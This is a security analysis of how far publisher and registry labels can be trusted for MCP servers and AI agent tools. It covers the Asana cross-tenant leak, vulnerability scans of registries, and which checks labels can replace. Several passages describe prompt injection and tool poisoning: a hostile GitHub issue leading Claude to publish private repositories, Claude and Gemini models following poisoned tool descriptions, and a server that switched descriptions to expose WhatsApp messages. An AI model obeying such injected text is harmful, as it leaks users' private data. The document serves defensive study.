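Users of a hosted server don't have to do any of this work. Asana, a project management software company, released its own MCP server on May 1, 2025, as an opt-in feature. It let AI applications read and change a customer's projects and tasks. OpenAI recommends official servers like this one, hosted by the company that provides the service.

The server had a flaw that could show one organisation's data to users in another. Asana told customers that the problem was a "bug in our code" and "not a result of a hack or malicious activity on our systems," according to a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025). According to UpGuard, the flaw seems to have been there since the release, so it lasted about five weeks. Asana has not explained the mistake in detail. Lyons reported in *The Register* in June 2025 that the company's incident report did not describe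 the coding error.

Asana discovered the flaw on June 4, took the server offline and fixed the code. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that Asana described the downtime as "maintenance" on June 5 and first mentioned a bug on June 16. During those 11 days, customers who followed the status page would have known that the server was unavailable, but not that their data might have been exposed. Asana notified affected customers on June 16, and the server returned on June 17.

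Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the flaw affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That is less than 1%, but most of the others had presumably never used the server. Asana notified every customer with at least one user who had, so the 1,000 may be nearly all the customers who had used it. For someone deciding whether to connect a hosted server, the relevant figure is the share of customers using the server who were affected.

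There is little evidence on whether Asana's customers saw each other's data. UpGuard and Lyons both wrote that there was no indication that they had, and Asana's statement that nobody hacked it only addresses the cause of the flaw. But Asana also asked customers to review what they had recently accessed through the server and delete anything that belonged to another organisation, which suggests that it could not rule out exposure. Customers could request logs to investigate further. A user might not have noticed another organisation's data if an AI application had summarised it along with their own.

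No check by the customer would have found this flaw in advance. The publisher was genuine, customers could not scan the server's code, and an approval prompt would have shown an ordinary request. Limiting permissions might have reduced the damage. UpGuard describes the possible exposure as restricted to what the MCP user had permission to see, so an organisation that connected an account with access to one project probably put less data at risk than one that connected an administrator's account.

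### Inspection, data, updates and breaches

Two cases can't show whether local or hosted servers have more flaws, but they do show what each arrangement leaves to the user.

| Question | Local server, as at Corelight | Hosted server, as at Asana |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the code? | The user, if it stays the same long enough | The vendor |
| Who sees the data? | The client, the model's provider, the service behind the tool, and any package in the server | The client, the model's provider and the vendor; possibly other customers if the vendor fails to keep them apart |
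| Who controls updates? | The user if the server is frozen; otherwise partly the maintainers of its packages | The vendor |
| Who bears a breach? | The user, who also has to discover it | The customer whose data leaks; the vendor investigates |

The local server is clearly easier to inspect than a vendor-hosted one, but this helps only people who inspect it. Reading 69 packages is a large job, and on Corelight's workstation a reviewer would have had to repeat part of it every couple of days. Freezing the server makes inspection practical, because the user or a colleague can then review a fixed set of files and check only the differences when updating.

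Data from a local server usually still leaves the user's machine, because the client passes each result to the model, which usually runs on its provider's computers. A mix-up between customers, like Asana's, could not happen inside a local server with only one user. This protection is lost if a company runs one copy for all its staff. GitHub's server had a flaw that could mix up the credentials of people who shared it, although the data would have stayed among colleagues if the company ran the server only for them.

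A vendor that hosts its own server can fix a flaw for every customer at once. After Asana repaired its server, no customer could go on using the faulty version. Anthropic's Git server had to be updated on each user's machine, and some copies are presumably still vulnerable. But a vendor can also introduce a flaw for everyone at once, and customers have no older version to fall back on. Asana tells customers to follow its changelog for changes to its tools. A server can also move to a different host without notice. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved while keeping the same name.

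Customers of a hosted server also rely on companies they did not choose. Asana (2025) reported that its MCP server failed for about 100 users over three hours that November because a Cloudflare storage service it depends on had gone down. The failure only interrupted service, but it shows that a "vendor-hosted" server can depend on several companies, much as a "self-hosted" one can depend on the developers of 69 packages.

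Responsibility for a breach is less clear than either label suggests. Asana investigated the flaw, offered logs and reset every connection, leaving customers to reconnect if they wanted to. Someone running a local server would have had to investigate alone, and might not have known there was a flaw. But Asana could not make its customers' exposed data private again. In a note to customers, Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, describes its own hosted server as "trusted" but calls the use of MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action". The note is not a contract and doesn't settle who would pay for a flaw in that server, but customers who rely on the word "trusted" should also consider that Atlassian describes using these clients as the customer's choice.

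### Zero trust and the local tool

Companies used to protect their networks mainly at the edge, with a firewall between the internet and everything inside. An attacker who got in could move from one machine to the next with little resistance. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US standards institute NIST, sets out a different approach. A company assumes that an attacker may already be inside, and grants no trust "based solely on" where a machine is or who owns it. A request from the company's own computer has to meet the same security requirements as one from outside.

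The word "solely" leaves room for ownership to count for something, since a company can install credentials on its own machines that make it more confident about who is sending a request. But Rose and colleagues reject treating ownership as sufficient. By that standard, "it runs on my own machine" is a poor reason to drop an approval prompt or a scan.

Rose and colleagues' airport example fits Corelight's workstation well. After security screening, everyone in the boarding area counts as trusted, and nobody checks them again. Rose and colleagues call such an area an "implicit trust zone" and want it to be as small as possible. On the workstation, the zone included all 69 packages inside the server, so code in any of them could have used the access that the administrator had given to the server as a whole.

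Rose and colleagues apply their rules to programs as well as people, so an organisation could apply them to a local MCP server. It would give the server its own credential instead of the administrator's, with only the permissions its task requires. The firewall's management system would then evaluate each new session before allowing access, and could consider which software was installed on the machine. It would have to compare the full list of packages, because the server's version number had stayed the same through all 15 sets. The organisation would also watch the server's connections and look into any unfamiliar destination.

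The approach only partly covers a local tool, because a checkpoint can control only the requests that pass through it. A server that reads a private file on its own machine sends no request to the firewall or any other company system. A sandbox adds a checkpoint on that machine, and Rose and colleagues list sandboxing applications on a device as one way to implement zero trust. Their NIST guidance is written for organisations, but a laptop's owner can set up a sandbox without a security department.

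Verifying a request also doesn't reveal what prompted it. When a hostile issue led Claude to read private repositories through GitHub's server, the credential was genuine and the user had granted the access. A zero trust system would probably have allowed those calls, unless its rules had limited the credential to the public repository or flagged the unusual behaviour.

With a hosted server, the customer controls only one end of the connection. Zero trust would require Asana to check whether each user may see each piece of data, wherever the request comes from. Such checks keep customers' data separate, and that separation failed in 2025. A customer can't add the missing check to Asana's systems, but it can decide which of its employees may connect an AI application and how much of its data their accounts can reach.

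## Registry censuses: whether visible labels predict security flaws

The Corelight and Asana cases show how particular arrangements can fail, but not whether tools with good labels have fewer flaws than other tools. Answering that requires examining thousands of tools. In August 2026, Kraishan copied the entries for all 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry and scanned as much of their code as possible. Every server in the registry is supposed to have a verified name, so the results also show how often tools with verified names have serious flaws.

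Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 servers, about two thirds of the total. Of the rest, 4,453 gave no usable GitHub address and 2,548 pointed to repositories that no longer existed. Some of these servers may still offer a package users could inspect. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the registry (16.0%) offered no implementation to examine. Users have little besides the label and description to judge those servers by.

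### What the scanner found

Kraishan's scanner searched for 31 text patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. It found at least one match in 15.2% of the scanned servers, and at least one high-severity match in 11.1%. The most common kind by far was unauthenticated network exposure, where a server accepts connections from any machine, turns off its login check or lets any website call it.

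A matching pattern doesn't prove a weakness is real, so Kraishan checked 414 items by hand. Of these, 294 were findings, 42 from each of seven classes, and the other 120 were files in which the scanner had found nothing. Of the 294 findings, 165 (56%) were real. Accuracy varied so much between classes that Kraishan corrected each class's rate separately, multiplying the share of servers flagged by the share of checked findings that were real. The table shows the high-severity classes.

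| Class | Servers flagged | Checked findings that were real | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Token passthrough (forwarding the user's credential to another service) | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Command injection (letting an input run as a command) | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description) | 0% | None to check | None |

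Few servers had more than one kind of weakness, so the corrected figures can be added, giving a total of about 7.6%, compared with the 11.1% the scanner reported. One person did all the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add weaknesses the scanner missed. The true share could be a good deal higher than 7.6%. Two of the 120 files without findings (1.7%) contained a real weakness, and the average repository contributed 19 files. If each file had an independent 1.7% chance of a missed weakness, about 27% of repositories would contain at least one. Two files are far too few for a precise estimate, and missed weaknesses probably cluster in the same repositories, which would lower that figure.

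Other studies give very different figures, partly because they use different detectors. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) ran three code analysers on 222 Python servers and found at least one weakness in 86.0% of them. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 servers but ran a general-purpose vulnerability scanner on only the 583 with at least ten GitHub stars. They found vulnerabilities in 42 of those, or 7.2%. Kraishan and others report the 7.2% as a share of all 1,899 servers.

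Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* covered 67,057 servers from six registries in the summer of 2025. Its scanner found exploitable flaws in 833 servers from four of those registries, or about 1.6% of their listings. Because rates range from 1.6% to 86%, a user can't sensibly compare two servers' results if they came from different scanners.

### Poisoned descriptions

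Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning, so Kraishan calculates that the true share is unlikely to exceed 0.027%, or about four of the scanned servers. This is slightly too confident, because the scanner could check only the tool definitions it recovered, which came from 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. For those repositories alone, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. The calculation also assumes that the scanner detects any poisoning present, and Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner would miss disguised instructions.

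Crude poisoning is probably rare in public registries, although researchers have written about it a great deal. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions among tens of thousands. Hasan and colleagues reported possible tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers, but that was four of the 73 they managed to scan with an early version of a specialised tool, a result compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%.

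Poisoned descriptions can still do damage where they occur. Li and Gao tested them on four clients, running each combination of client and model five times. In Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions to misuse the client's built-in tools every time. Gemini sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal but still followed them. All the models tested are now old.

Li and Gao also found a fault in Cursor that made a server's label irrelevant. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always called the tool from the server listed first in its configuration file, even if the model had chosen the other. A user could approve of the server the model chose, and Cursor could still send the call to a different one.

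### What stars, size and age predict

Users seldom read a server's code, so Kraishan examined whether anything they can easily see predicts a high-severity finding. Kraishan used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a finding (the chance of a finding divided by the chance of none) while the others stay the same. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
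|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars, per log unit | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Number of files, per log unit | 1.94 | 1.81 to 2.09 |
| Age of the repository, per log unit | 1.38 | 1.29 to 1.48 |
| Archived repository | 1.52 | 1.05 to 2.21 |
| Updated within 180 days | 1.22 | 0.89 to 1.68 |
| Has a licence | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.19 |

Kraishan calls popularity a weak signal, but an odds ratio of 0.78 per log unit implies a large difference between servers with no stars and servers with many. A server goes up one log unit each time its star count, plus one, multiplies by about 2.7. Going from zero stars to 1,000 takes 6.9 units, which multiplies the odds of a high-severity finding by 0.78 to the power of 6.9, or about 0.18. If a server with no stars had an 11.1% chance of such a finding, one with 1,000 stars and the same size and age would have a chance of about 2.2%.

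Among servers of the same size and age, those with more stars have lower odds of a finding. This rarely helps a user, because popular servers are usually larger, and larger servers have higher odds. By Kraishan's estimates, a server with 1,000 stars and 39 files has about the same odds of a finding as one of the same age with no stars and two files. Part of the effect of size comes from the scanner, since more code gives its patterns more chances to match.

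Most servers also differ very little in popularity. The median server has one star, and going from zero stars to one multiplies the odds by only 0.84. Across all scanned servers, the rank correlation between stars and findings was 0.008, practically zero. ThreatCluster's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Thousands of MCP Servers* (2026) summarises a July report by Trend AI Security that also found no correlation with popularity.

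The regression's pseudo-*R*² of 0.050 measures how well all six characteristics predict findings together. In its usual form, it is

pseudo-*R*² = 1 − ln *L*(model) / ln *L*(average)

where *L* is the probability of the observed results, first according to the model and then if every server had the same average chance. A value of 0 means that the characteristics don't help at all, and 1 means perfect prediction. At 0.050, they help only slightly. This is compatible with the large effect of 1,000 stars, because few servers have anything like that many. The score would probably be somewhat higher if the scanner were more accurate. About a third of the high-severity findings were false alarms, and there is no particular reason for a licence or a star count to predict those.

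Kraishan also sorted the servers into tenths by stars. The second-lowest tenth had the highest rate of high-severity findings, 18.6%. Something other than popularity sets it apart from its neighbours, because 7,156 servers have no stars and the whole of that tenth must be among them. Kraishan's suggestion that these servers are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers therefore can't be right. The most popular tenth had a rate of 7.5%, compared with about 11.5% for all the other servers together, so choosing a very popular server reduces the risk by roughly a third.

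Two less familiar signs predicted security flaws better. Of the 308 servers still using SSE, a deprecated way of connecting to a remote server, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement. Servers that had silently changed what they advertised had 2.96 times the odds of a finding. That comparison did not adjust for size or age, so it may partly reflect large projects changing more often. Both signs are in the registry's data, and a client could show them to users beside the star count.

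### How often registry entries change

Among servers with more than one published version, 51.1% changed what they advertised. These 4,547 servers make up 21% of the whole registry.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) compared 120 copies of the registry saved over 89 days and found that three quarters of its entries never changed. The two studies' results are nearly the same when both are calculated as a share of all servers.

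| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | April 30 to July 28, 2026 |
| What counts as a change | A new description, package or web address | Any change to the entry |
| Servers that changed | 21% of 21,643 | 24.8% of 18,748 |

The close match is partly luck. Kraishan covered a longer period, which should produce more changes, but Bharti also counted small changes, such as a new version number.

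The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. Bharti found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Compounding the typical daily rate of 1.47% would overstate this as 35.8%, because the same servers kept changing. Descriptions changed in only 3.3% of entries over 30 days.

New servers change most often. Among those that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. This helps explain one of Kraishan's more alarming results, a median of zero days before a server's first change. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed. But the median leaves out servers that never changed, and the count presumably starts when the publisher first lists the server, not when a user installs it. Many of these early changes may just be publishers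 correcting a new entry.

Early changes still matter because so much of the registry is new. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which its publisher updates monthly, counted 64,935 servers in mid-November 2026. That would be three times Kraishan's August total, if both counted servers the same way.

Bharti also runs a scanner that judges registry descriptions, and used the saved copies to check whether the scanner's verdicts were still current. Of 18,543 verdicts on display, 747 (4.0%) applied to text that the publisher no longer used. In 368 cases, the publisher had changed the description after the scan. In the other 379, the verdict was already out of date when issued, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Expiry dates would have caught only 13 of the 747. These figures come from one scanner, and Bharti has not released its records.

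Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, and none of the new arrivals. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and scanning the whole registry from time to time. Rechecking after a hash change follows the same principle as binding a user's approval to a tool's content. It would also be very little work for an automated scanner, since about 39 descriptions changed each day in July.

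Both studies cover only what publishers write in the registry. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contains tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. A server can therefore change everything its tools do without changing its registry entry.

### Moved servers and abandoned names

In the registry, 370 servers (1.7%) moved to a different host while keeping their names. Kraishan does not claim that any of the moves was malicious and expects that most were routine, but a takeover would look the same in the registry as a routine move.

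Bharti found a similar ambiguity in 764 names that vanished from the registry and later returned, some more than once. Of the 778 returns, 43 had a changed entry. Nearly all the others were identical, which suggests a temporary fault. The saved copies don't record who owned a name, so Bharti could not tell whether any of the names had changed owners.

Entries also seem to last longer than servers. Only 0.7% of the registry's entries were missing at the end of Bharti's 89 days. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested servers on the public internet, found that 41.6% of those it had confirmed were gone about 72 hours later. The two studies did not follow the same servers, but a listing is poor evidence that anyone still runs the server behind it.

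Li and Gao looked for account names that an attacker could take over. In four catalogues that mostly link to code on GitHub, they found 212 listings whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts, leaving the names free for anyone to register. Another 304 pointed to names that owners had given up when they renamed their accounts. GitHub redirects visitors from an old name to the new one, but the redirect stops if an attacker registers the old name and recreates the repository. The catalogue would then send users to the attacker's code under the original developer's name. Li and Gao did not report that anyone had done this.

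They also found nine GitHub access tokens in setup examples on the catalogue mcp.so, apparently because publishers had misunderstood a template and pasted in their own. Five still worked, and an attacker could have used one of them to alter the publisher's genuine repository.

### Official and community servers compared

Of these studies, only the one by Hasan and colleagues directly compares official servers, which come from the company behind the service, with other servers. Kraishan's regression did not include this distinction, and Bharti didn't separate the two groups either. Hasan and colleagues started from a list that Anthropic maintained in March 2025, which separated "official integrations" by companies from "community servers", and added servers they found on GitHub. After they removed servers with fewer than ten stars, 61 official servers, 184 community servers and 338 others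 remained.

The scanner found no vulnerabilities in the 61 official servers. All 42 affected servers were in the other two groups, a combined rate of 8.0%. If official servers had the same rate, the chance of finding none would be less than 1%, so the difference is probably real. But the sample is small, so the true rate for official servers could still be as high as about 6%. Hasan and colleagues note that earlier research found a similar advantage for official Docker images.

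Half of the affected servers had exposed credentials, such as keys for OpenAI's or Google's services left in the code. Companies are more likely than individuals to check for this automatically before publishing, which may explain much of the difference. But official servers had the same median number of serious code-quality problems as community servers (three), and they did not have significantly fewer bugs. A code scan would also not have revealed the danger demonstrated in GitHub's official server, because that attack did not depend on a bug.

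The groups also did not cleanly separate companies' servers from everyone else's. Hasan and colleagues name five projects with more than five vulnerabilities each. Two of them, Higress and Convex's backend, are in GitHub accounts named after the companies Alibaba and Convex. Since no official server had a vulnerability, both projects must have been in one of the other groups. "Official" in this study therefore meant that Anthropic had listed the server as official, which is narrower than "published by a company". If the study had counted every company's own server as official, the official group would have included servers with vulnerabilities.

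These results give the official label some support. Servers that Anthropic listed as official in early 2025 had fewer of the careless mistakes that an ordinary scanner detects. The results don't show how official servers compare today or whether they are better at handling hostile text.

### Malicious tools from unknown publishers

The studies so far mostly counted mistakes rather than deliberate malice. A publisher's identity should matter more for malice, because a company that knowingly shipped malware under its own name would be easy to find.

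In early 2026, Koi, the security company that exposed postmark-mcp, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone could publish. It found 341 malicious skills, or about 12%, but 335 of them appeared to belong to a single campaign. Excluding those, six of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious, or about 0.2%. Because one attacker can upload hundreds of skills, the share of malicious skills is a poor measure of the share of malicious publishers. A user picking a skill at random at the time still had about a 12% chance of getting a malicious one.

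OX Security surveyed software components between July and October 2026 and described what the malicious tools contained. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that OX flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs during installation or loading. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44% contained instructions to send data out, and none contained code that runs during installation or loading. A scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss many of these skills.

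OX's 22% is compatible with Kraishan's finding of no tool poisoning because it is a share of servers that OX already considered suspicious, whereas Kraishan scanned a whole registry. Estimating how common poisoning is from OX's percentage would require knowing how many servers OX flagged.

OX also reported that 82% of the malicious MCP servers were malicious in the first version it observed. The share that were malicious from their first release is probably lower, because OX began observing in July 2026 and would have counted servers that turned malicious before then as malicious from the start. If most were still malicious from their first release, then postmark-mcp, whose early releases were harmless, is the exception, and checking a tool carefully at first use would catch more attacks than watching for changes.

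OX could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. Its published figures don't compare how often malicious and harmless servers lack a known owner, so they don't show whether servers without one are more dangerous. Koi's count doesn't compare known with unknown publishers either. Both companies sell security products and gain customers when people distrust public tools. OX's chief executive, for example, used the survey to call for "a new model for software trust". This commercial interest is a reason to check how they chose their denominators, but the malicious tools they found are still real.

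### When bad sites seek the label

A trust label can be worse than uninformative, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied the seals that websites display to show that an outside organisation has certified them. He compared lists of certified sites with a security company's tests of which sites were safe. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without its seal. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, so it did not arise just because simple personal pages need no certificate.

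Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, not that the seal made sites dishonest. Those with the most to gain from a label are often those who deserve it least. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. If the issuer verifies little, dubious sites can get the seal as easily as anyone.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 sites are dishonest, and that 5% of honest sites and 10% of dishonest sites apply for a seal. If the issuer accepts them all, 48 honest and 4 dishonest sites have the seal. Then 7.7% of certified sites are dishonest, compared with 3.8% of the rest, so a user would do better to avoid the seal. If the issuer instead rejects three of the four dishonest applicants, the dishonest share of certified sites falls to 2.0%, about half the share among the rest, even though dishonest sites are still twice as likely to apply.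 Edelman did not find the same problem at BBBOnLine, a stricter issuer that certified far fewer sites.

The effect should be weaker for labels that a dishonest publisher can't easily obtain. A stranger can't become the official vendor of Stripe's server by applying, which may be one reason Hasan and colleagues found official servers to be better than others. Labels that anyone can get easily are more susceptible to the effect. The FakeGit operators had a strong incentive to appear in as many catalogues as possible, while the developer of a well-known tool may never submit it. A catalogue could test for this by comparing how often tools with and without a particular badge turn out to be malicious, but none of the studies described here made this comparison.

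## What the cases share, and which checks a label can replace

The registry studies suggest that some labels are associated with fewer flaws on average. The individual cases show more clearly how relying on a label can go wrong and which check would have helped.

| Case | Label | Was it true? | What went wrong | Check that would have caught or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeGit repositories | A familiar project's name | No | Downloads stole passwords | Comparing the account with the real project's |
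| ClawHub scopes | `@openclaw` and `@clawhub` | No | Unrelated accounts published code under official scopes | Enforcing ownership for older plugins too |
| postmark-mcp | Postmark's name | No | A later version copied emails to its developer | Looking for the package in Postmark's documentation |
| Cursor | The user's own approval | Out of date | A colleague could replace the approved command | Asking again after a change |
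| Anthropic's archived servers | The project's own namespace | Out of date | Agents installed servers that nobody will fix | Checking whether anyone still maintains the server |
| Corelight's workstation | Self-hosted, exact version | Out of date for the packages inside | One server ran with 15 sets of packages in five weeks | Installing from a lock file with hashes |
| dforge-mcp | Valid provenance | Yes, but hijacked | A release contained malware | Waiting a day to install |
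| Red Hat's packages | Reserved namespace, valid provenance | Yes, but hijacked | Releases contained malware | Probably the same delay |
| GitHub's server | Official vendor | Yes | A stranger's issue led Claude to publish private data | Limiting the token to one repository |
| Anthropic's Git server | Official publisher | Yes | Bugs let attackers read and erase files | Reviewing the code, or a sandbox |
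| Asana's server | Vendor-hosted | Yes | A bug could show customers each other's data | None in advance; a narrower account would have exposed less |

In the FakeGit, ClawHub and postmark-mcp cases, the label was false because the tool did not come from its apparent publisher. Verifying names better prevents this kind of failure but does little about the other kinds.

In the Cursor, archived-server and Corelight cases, the label described an earlier state of the tool. Software can catch most failures of this kind by comparing what is about to run with what the user approved. That comparison would miss the archived servers, whose files had not changed, so a client also has to look up their maintenance status.

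The labels on dforge-mcp and Red Hat's packages were true, but an attacker had taken over an account that could publish. When that happens, every check of origin still confirms the right publisher. A hosting company can create the same danger for many publishers at once. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* describes a flaw at Smithery.ai, a service that hosts MCP servers, which exposed a token that gave broad control over more than 3,000 of them. Anyone who used the token could have deployed rogue servers there, however careful the publishers were.

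GitHub's, Anthropic's and Asana's own servers were labeled accurately, but the labels had no bearing on the harm, which came from a stranger's text or a programming mistake.

Some attacks combine these failures. The NSA sheet describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to the same client as a trusted third-party WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions caused the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The user's approval was therefore out of date, and the WhatsApp server's good reputation did not protect the messages.

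These cases can't show how often each kind of failure happens, since we know about them only because something went wrong. But limiting what the tool could reach would have reduced the damage in most of them, regardless of the label. The clearest exception is postmark-mcp, which needed only permission to send mail to do harm, and any user would have given it that permission.

### When a check is worth its cost

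A check is worth keeping when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of harm given the label, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, *d* is the share of that loss the check prevents, and *c* is the cost of the check. This is the earlier rule turned round, with *L* in place of *H*.

In an invented example, a community tool reads one team's calendar, and an official tool can change every repository a company owns.

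| | Community tool | Official tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, *p* | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Loss, *L* | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Share prevented, *d* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the check | 100 | 200 |

The official tool is a tenth as likely to cause harm, but checking it is worth twice as much because it has wider permissions. If the check costs $150 a year, the company should keep the check for the official tool and drop it for the community one, which is the opposite of what most products that use labels to reduce checks would do.

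Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the comparison depends only on ratios. If *d* is the same for both tools, the check is worth more on the official one when its possible loss increases by a larger factor than its chance of harm decreases. Here, the loss is 20 times larger and the chance is 10 times smaller. The studies described earlier did not measure whether people give official tools wider permissions, but it is plausible that they do. People are presumably more willing to trust such tools with important work, and the NSA sheet describes users granting GitHub's server blanket access.

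The example also treats *p* as a single number, although several risks contribute to it. Suppose each tool has a 0.001 chance of passing on hostile text that leads to harm. The label doesn't change this part of *p*, so a check that stops half of such attacks is worth $5 for the community tool and $100 for the official one.

Reducing the possible loss, *L*, changes the result more than a better label would. If the company limits the official tool to one unimportant repository, which lowers *L* to $10,000, the original check is worth only $10 and the company could reasonably drop it.

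One check can also reduce the value of another. If a scan has already prevented half of the expected loss, a review that would catch half of the remainder is worth half as much as before. If the review would catch only what the scan already catches, it is worth nothing. The rule is also based on averages, so a small company that a single $200,000 loss would bankrupt should keep some checks that fail the rule.

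### Checks that a good label can lighten

Impersonation screening checks whether a tool really comes from its apparent publisher. A label can replace this check more fully than any other, provided the client has verified the label. Someone still has to get the exact name from the publisher's own website, but the client can then compare names and the web addresses of remote servers automatically.

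A code scan costs so little that a label rarely justifies skipping it. If a scan costs $1 and would prevent a tenth of a $10,000 loss, it is worth running whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. The main expense is having a person read the findings, many of which are false alarms. A good label can help that person decide what to read first. Official servers had fewer detectable vulnerabilities in the study by Hasan and colleagues, so a busy reviewer could reasonably leave minor findings in a known company's tool until later.

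A label can save the most time in installation review, where a skilled person would otherwise read the code. For an official tool with narrow permissions, a reviewer might skip the code and check only whether the publisher still maintains the tool, which command starts it and what credentials it needs. This is safer if the label records that someone competent has reviewed the exact files, identified by a hash. A badge that confirms only the publisher's identity is a weaker reason to skip the code.

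The NSA sheet is stricter. It tells organisations that audit code to apply their most stringent review to MCP servers, particularly newer integrations, and makes no exception for well-known publishers. That level of review makes sense for a server that will hold an administrator's credentials, but seems excessive for one that only reads public documentation.

### Checks that should stay whatever the label

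Permission limits should not depend on a tool's label. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a hypothetical example. An organisation lets a purchasing agent use its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Even an accurate label on the tool might not show what the agent can access. Limits do block some legitimate tasks, but most of that disruption comes once, at set-up.

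Approval prompts should depend on the action. The joint guidance recommends human approval for actions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress" (sending data out of the network). It also recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Harmless calls can go ahead without a prompt even if the tool comes from a community developer, provided its permissions are narrow.

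It is hard to know which calls are harmless. A client often relies on the author's annotations, and it is reasonable to believe a reputable author's annotations more readily, so labels matter somewhat here. But a bug in Anthropic's Git server allowed a tool that should only have compared files to erase them. A list of consequential actions maintained by the operator is safer, although keeping it current takes work. Fetching a web link can also send data out. If the client asked about every link, people would again approve by habit, so the operator could approve certain destinations in advance and have the client ask only about others.

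Clients should treat a tool's output as untrusted, even when the tool itself is trustworthy. The NSA sheet explicitly applies this rule to components an organisation has already vetted. Tools that return only their publisher's own text, such as OpenAI's documentation server, are a partial exception, because the label then identifies who wrote the text as well as who published the tool. An attacker could still hijack such a server, and many of the most useful official tools, including those for mail and code hosting, exist to carry other people's text.

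The NSA sheet recommends enforcing this with filters that check the length of outputs, search for forbidden words and look for prompt injections. Attackers can reword their text to get past filters, so restricting what the agent can do after it reads untrusted content is more dependable. Invariant Labs proposed one such restriction, a limit of one repository per session.

Monitoring has to continue too, because a tool can start to misbehave long after its user has checked the label. *MCP04:2025*, the software security foundation OWASP's entry on supply-chain attacks, lists warning signs that include changed hashes, new dependencies installed silently, and connections to unknown domains. A good label may make monitoring easier if the publisher documents which addresses its server normally contacts.

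Simple traffic monitoring would probably have missed postmark-mcp, because the server sent hidden copies of emails through the user's own mail service and its connections would have looked normal. A monitor would have had to check the recipients. SC Media suggests that simple traffic monitoring could have exposed a malicious server that stole emails, which is doubtful if it means postmark-mcp, as seems likely. The joint guidance also warns that a tool may operate outside an agent's monitoring system, in which case its logs could miss what the tool did.

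### The case for tiers based on labels

The best argument for tiers is that people have limited attention. They already approve many prompts by habit, so a policy of equal care for every tool may produce little care for any. People can see a label at a glance, but they have to guess *p*, *L* and *d*. If official tools have fewer flaws, it seems sensible to save attention for unknown ones. Tiers can work well when combined with other checks, as in Docker, which uses pinned code and reviewed updates alongside its publisher levels.

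This is a good argument for having fewer prompts, but a weaker one for using labels to decide which prompts to keep. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a day, 150 to official tools and 50 to community ones. Five calls send data out or delete something, and four of those go through official tools because the company keeps its mail and code there.

| Rule for prompting | Prompts per day | Consequential calls the user sees |
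|---|---|---|
| Every call to a community tool | 50 | 1 of 5 |
| Every consequential call | 5 | 5 of 5 |

The second rule shows the user every consequential call and interrupts a tenth as often. These numbers are invented, and they depend on the client being able to recognise consequential calls and on most of those calls going through official tools. Prompting by label would work better if the main danger were a malicious community tool whose calls looked harmless. But a malicious local server can do damage as soon as it starts, before any tool is called, so the best time to be suspicious of an unknown publisher is at installation.

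Tiers are therefore more useful for deciding how closely to examine a tool before installing it. A company with one reviewer and a hundred tool requests from staff needs some way to order the queue. It could review unknown tools first, along with official tools that ask for broad access. Once a tool is running, what it can do is a better guide to when a person should check it. Basing prompts on the consequences of an action also gives attackers less reason to seek a good label, because the label no longer turns the prompts off.

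### What current guidance recommends

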